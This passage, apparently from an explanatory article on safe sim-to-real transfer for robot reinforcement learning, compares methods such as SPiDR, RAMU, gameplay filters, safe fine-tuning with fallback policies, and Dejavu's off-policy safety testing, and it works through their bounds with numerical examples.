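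Training for the worst case is hard because the conditions that are worst for the reward may not be the worst for safety. For example, a sticky floor may slow the robot the most, while a slippery one causes the most damage. Training must also search for the worst conditions again as the policy changes. Proven methods exist, but As and colleagues argue that they are difficult to scale and require substantial changes to training software.

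As and colleagues compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method that is easier to scale. The two performed about equally well in simulated locomotion tasks. When trained with RAMU, the real Go1 followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but it completed every trial when trained with SPiDR. RAMU was trained in a single simulated world with its default settings, so this comparison is not a fair test of robust training in general. The researchers suggest that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

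Another approach is to train with an adversary that produces worst-case events and simulation errors. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained such an adversary together with a safety filter for four-legged robots, which blocks commands that would lead to a failure. On two real robots, the filter worked well when people tugged on them and on terrain that the simulator did not include. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* also makes a policy robust in simulation, and aims to guarantee safety even if the dynamics that matter for safety differ in the new environment.

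A policy trained to stay within safety limits in the worst simulated conditions may still break them on the real robot, because real conditions may be harsher. If engineers widen the simulated range to be sure of including reality, the policy may become too cautious to do its task. For example, if one of five simulated floors is sheet ice, the safest policy may be to stand still.

### Learning on the real robot

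If a robot can collect data after leaving the simulator, it can find out which of the simulated worlds it is in. Han and Feng (2026) prove a safety bound for this kind of adaptation in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. They describe each world with a short list of numbers, z, which the robot estimates from real data. The expected cost is then at most

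d + L_c × ε(N)

where d is the cost limit, L_c is the most that the cost can change per unit of error in z, and ε(N) is the average error after N pieces of real data. With a limit of 5 and an L_c of 10, an average error of 0.3 allows a cost of 8. If more data cuts the error to 0.05, the bound falls to 5.5.

This bound covers mistakes in identifying the world, which are only part of the sim-to-real gap. Han and Feng assume that the policy meets its limit in every world in the training range and that the real world is one of them. If every simulated world has the wrong contact model, no value of z describes reality, and more data does not fix this. Risk is also highest early on, because the robot has little data and the bound is loosest.

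Other methods change the policy itself on the real robot and add protection while it learns. *SLowRL* (2026) fine-tunes a four-legged robot's policy by training a very small set of parameters, while a safety filter monitors the robot and switches to a cautious recovery policy when necessary. The paper reports 46.5% less fine-tuning time than full fine-tuning, with almost no safety violations. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl and colleagues (2026) also let a robot try new actions and fall back on a conservative policy, which can come from a simulator. They prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning, and they tested the method on hardware.

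These methods need a signal that the robot is approaching its limit. Joint angles and body tilt show that a robot is about to fall. But if the robot does not measure the load on its gear teeth, it could strip a gear during fine-tuning before anything triggers the filter. The fallback policy must also be safe on the real robot, which is hard to establish if it was trained in the same simulator as the policy it replaces.

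### Testing a new policy with the old one's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for estimating the safety penalty of a policy trained in simulation before running it on the real system. The estimate uses data recorded from another policy that already runs safely there. This is possible if both policies choose their actions with some randomness.

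Suppose the old policy sets a plate down slowly in 80% of trials, at a cost of 1, and quickly in 20%, at a cost of 10. Its average cost is 2.8. The new policy would choose each action half the time. Dejavu therefore gives each slow trial a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each quick trial a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The estimated cost of the new policy is

0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5.5

With a limit of 5, Dejavu would reject the new policy before the policy ran on the robot. When an estimate is below the limit, Dejavu also calculates an upper bound that allows for chance variation in the data, and accepts the policy only if that bound is below the limit.

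If engineers keep testing new policies, an unsafe one will eventually pass by luck. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a fixed total risk among all future tests. In their experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, however many they tested. With a bad simulator, more candidates fail or each test needs more data, but the guarantee is no weaker because the tests use data from the real system.

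The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. The weights multiply over the steps of a trial, so if the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 50 recorded actions, the trial's total weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few trials then dominate the estimate, so the new policy has to stay close to the old one. Tangri and Calliess allowed up to 10 million steps of data in two of their three tasks, which would take a robot that acts 50 times a second about 56 hours to collect.

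All three tasks were simulated, and a second simulator stood in for the real system. Dejavu met its safety guarantee in each task. SPiDR also stayed within the limits but earned less reward, and Tangri and Calliess note that they had to tune SPiDR's penalty for each task.

Tangri and Calliess's guarantee for Dejavu also requires the simulator and the real system to have the same cost function, as the SPiDR proof does. Their test needs the real cost of every recorded step. The Go1 could supply this for a cost based on its joint angles, but engineers would need a force plate or similar equipment to measure impact forces. The guarantee also requires the real dynamics to stay the same, so it may not hold once a gear has worn down.

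Statistical tests before deployment are more common in simulation, where data is easier to collect. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes training that gradually enlarges the range of conditions in which policies for a pole on a cart and a quadrotor drone stay safe. The researchers put a policy on hardware only after a mathematical proof or a statistical test, and policies with a larger safe range transferred better. A larger safe range tolerates more simulation error, but a test in simulation cannot show whether the real error falls within that range.

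### Correcting the simulator with measurements

Engineers can also use real data to improve the simulator and then retrain the policy. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes methods that adjust the range of simulated worlds until it matches recordings of the real robot. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* proposes correcting a simulator's coefficients while the robot operates. Both reduce the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, whereas SPiDR leaves it in place and keeps the robot away from situations where it occurs.

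A more accurate simulator does not always produce a better policy. *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture blog on control theory, describes a self-driving car that performed just as well with a simple, inaccurate model as with a more detailed one. According to the blog, nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be, so engineers have to find out by experiment. For a safety limit, the simulator mainly has to be accurate about the quantity being limited.

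How well engineers can correct the simulator therefore depends heavily on which measurements they use. In the force-plate test by Hong and colleagues, the uncorrected simulator already matched the robot's rocking closely, but its foot force was far off. A program that adjusted the simulator to match only the rocking would have had almost nothing to correct.
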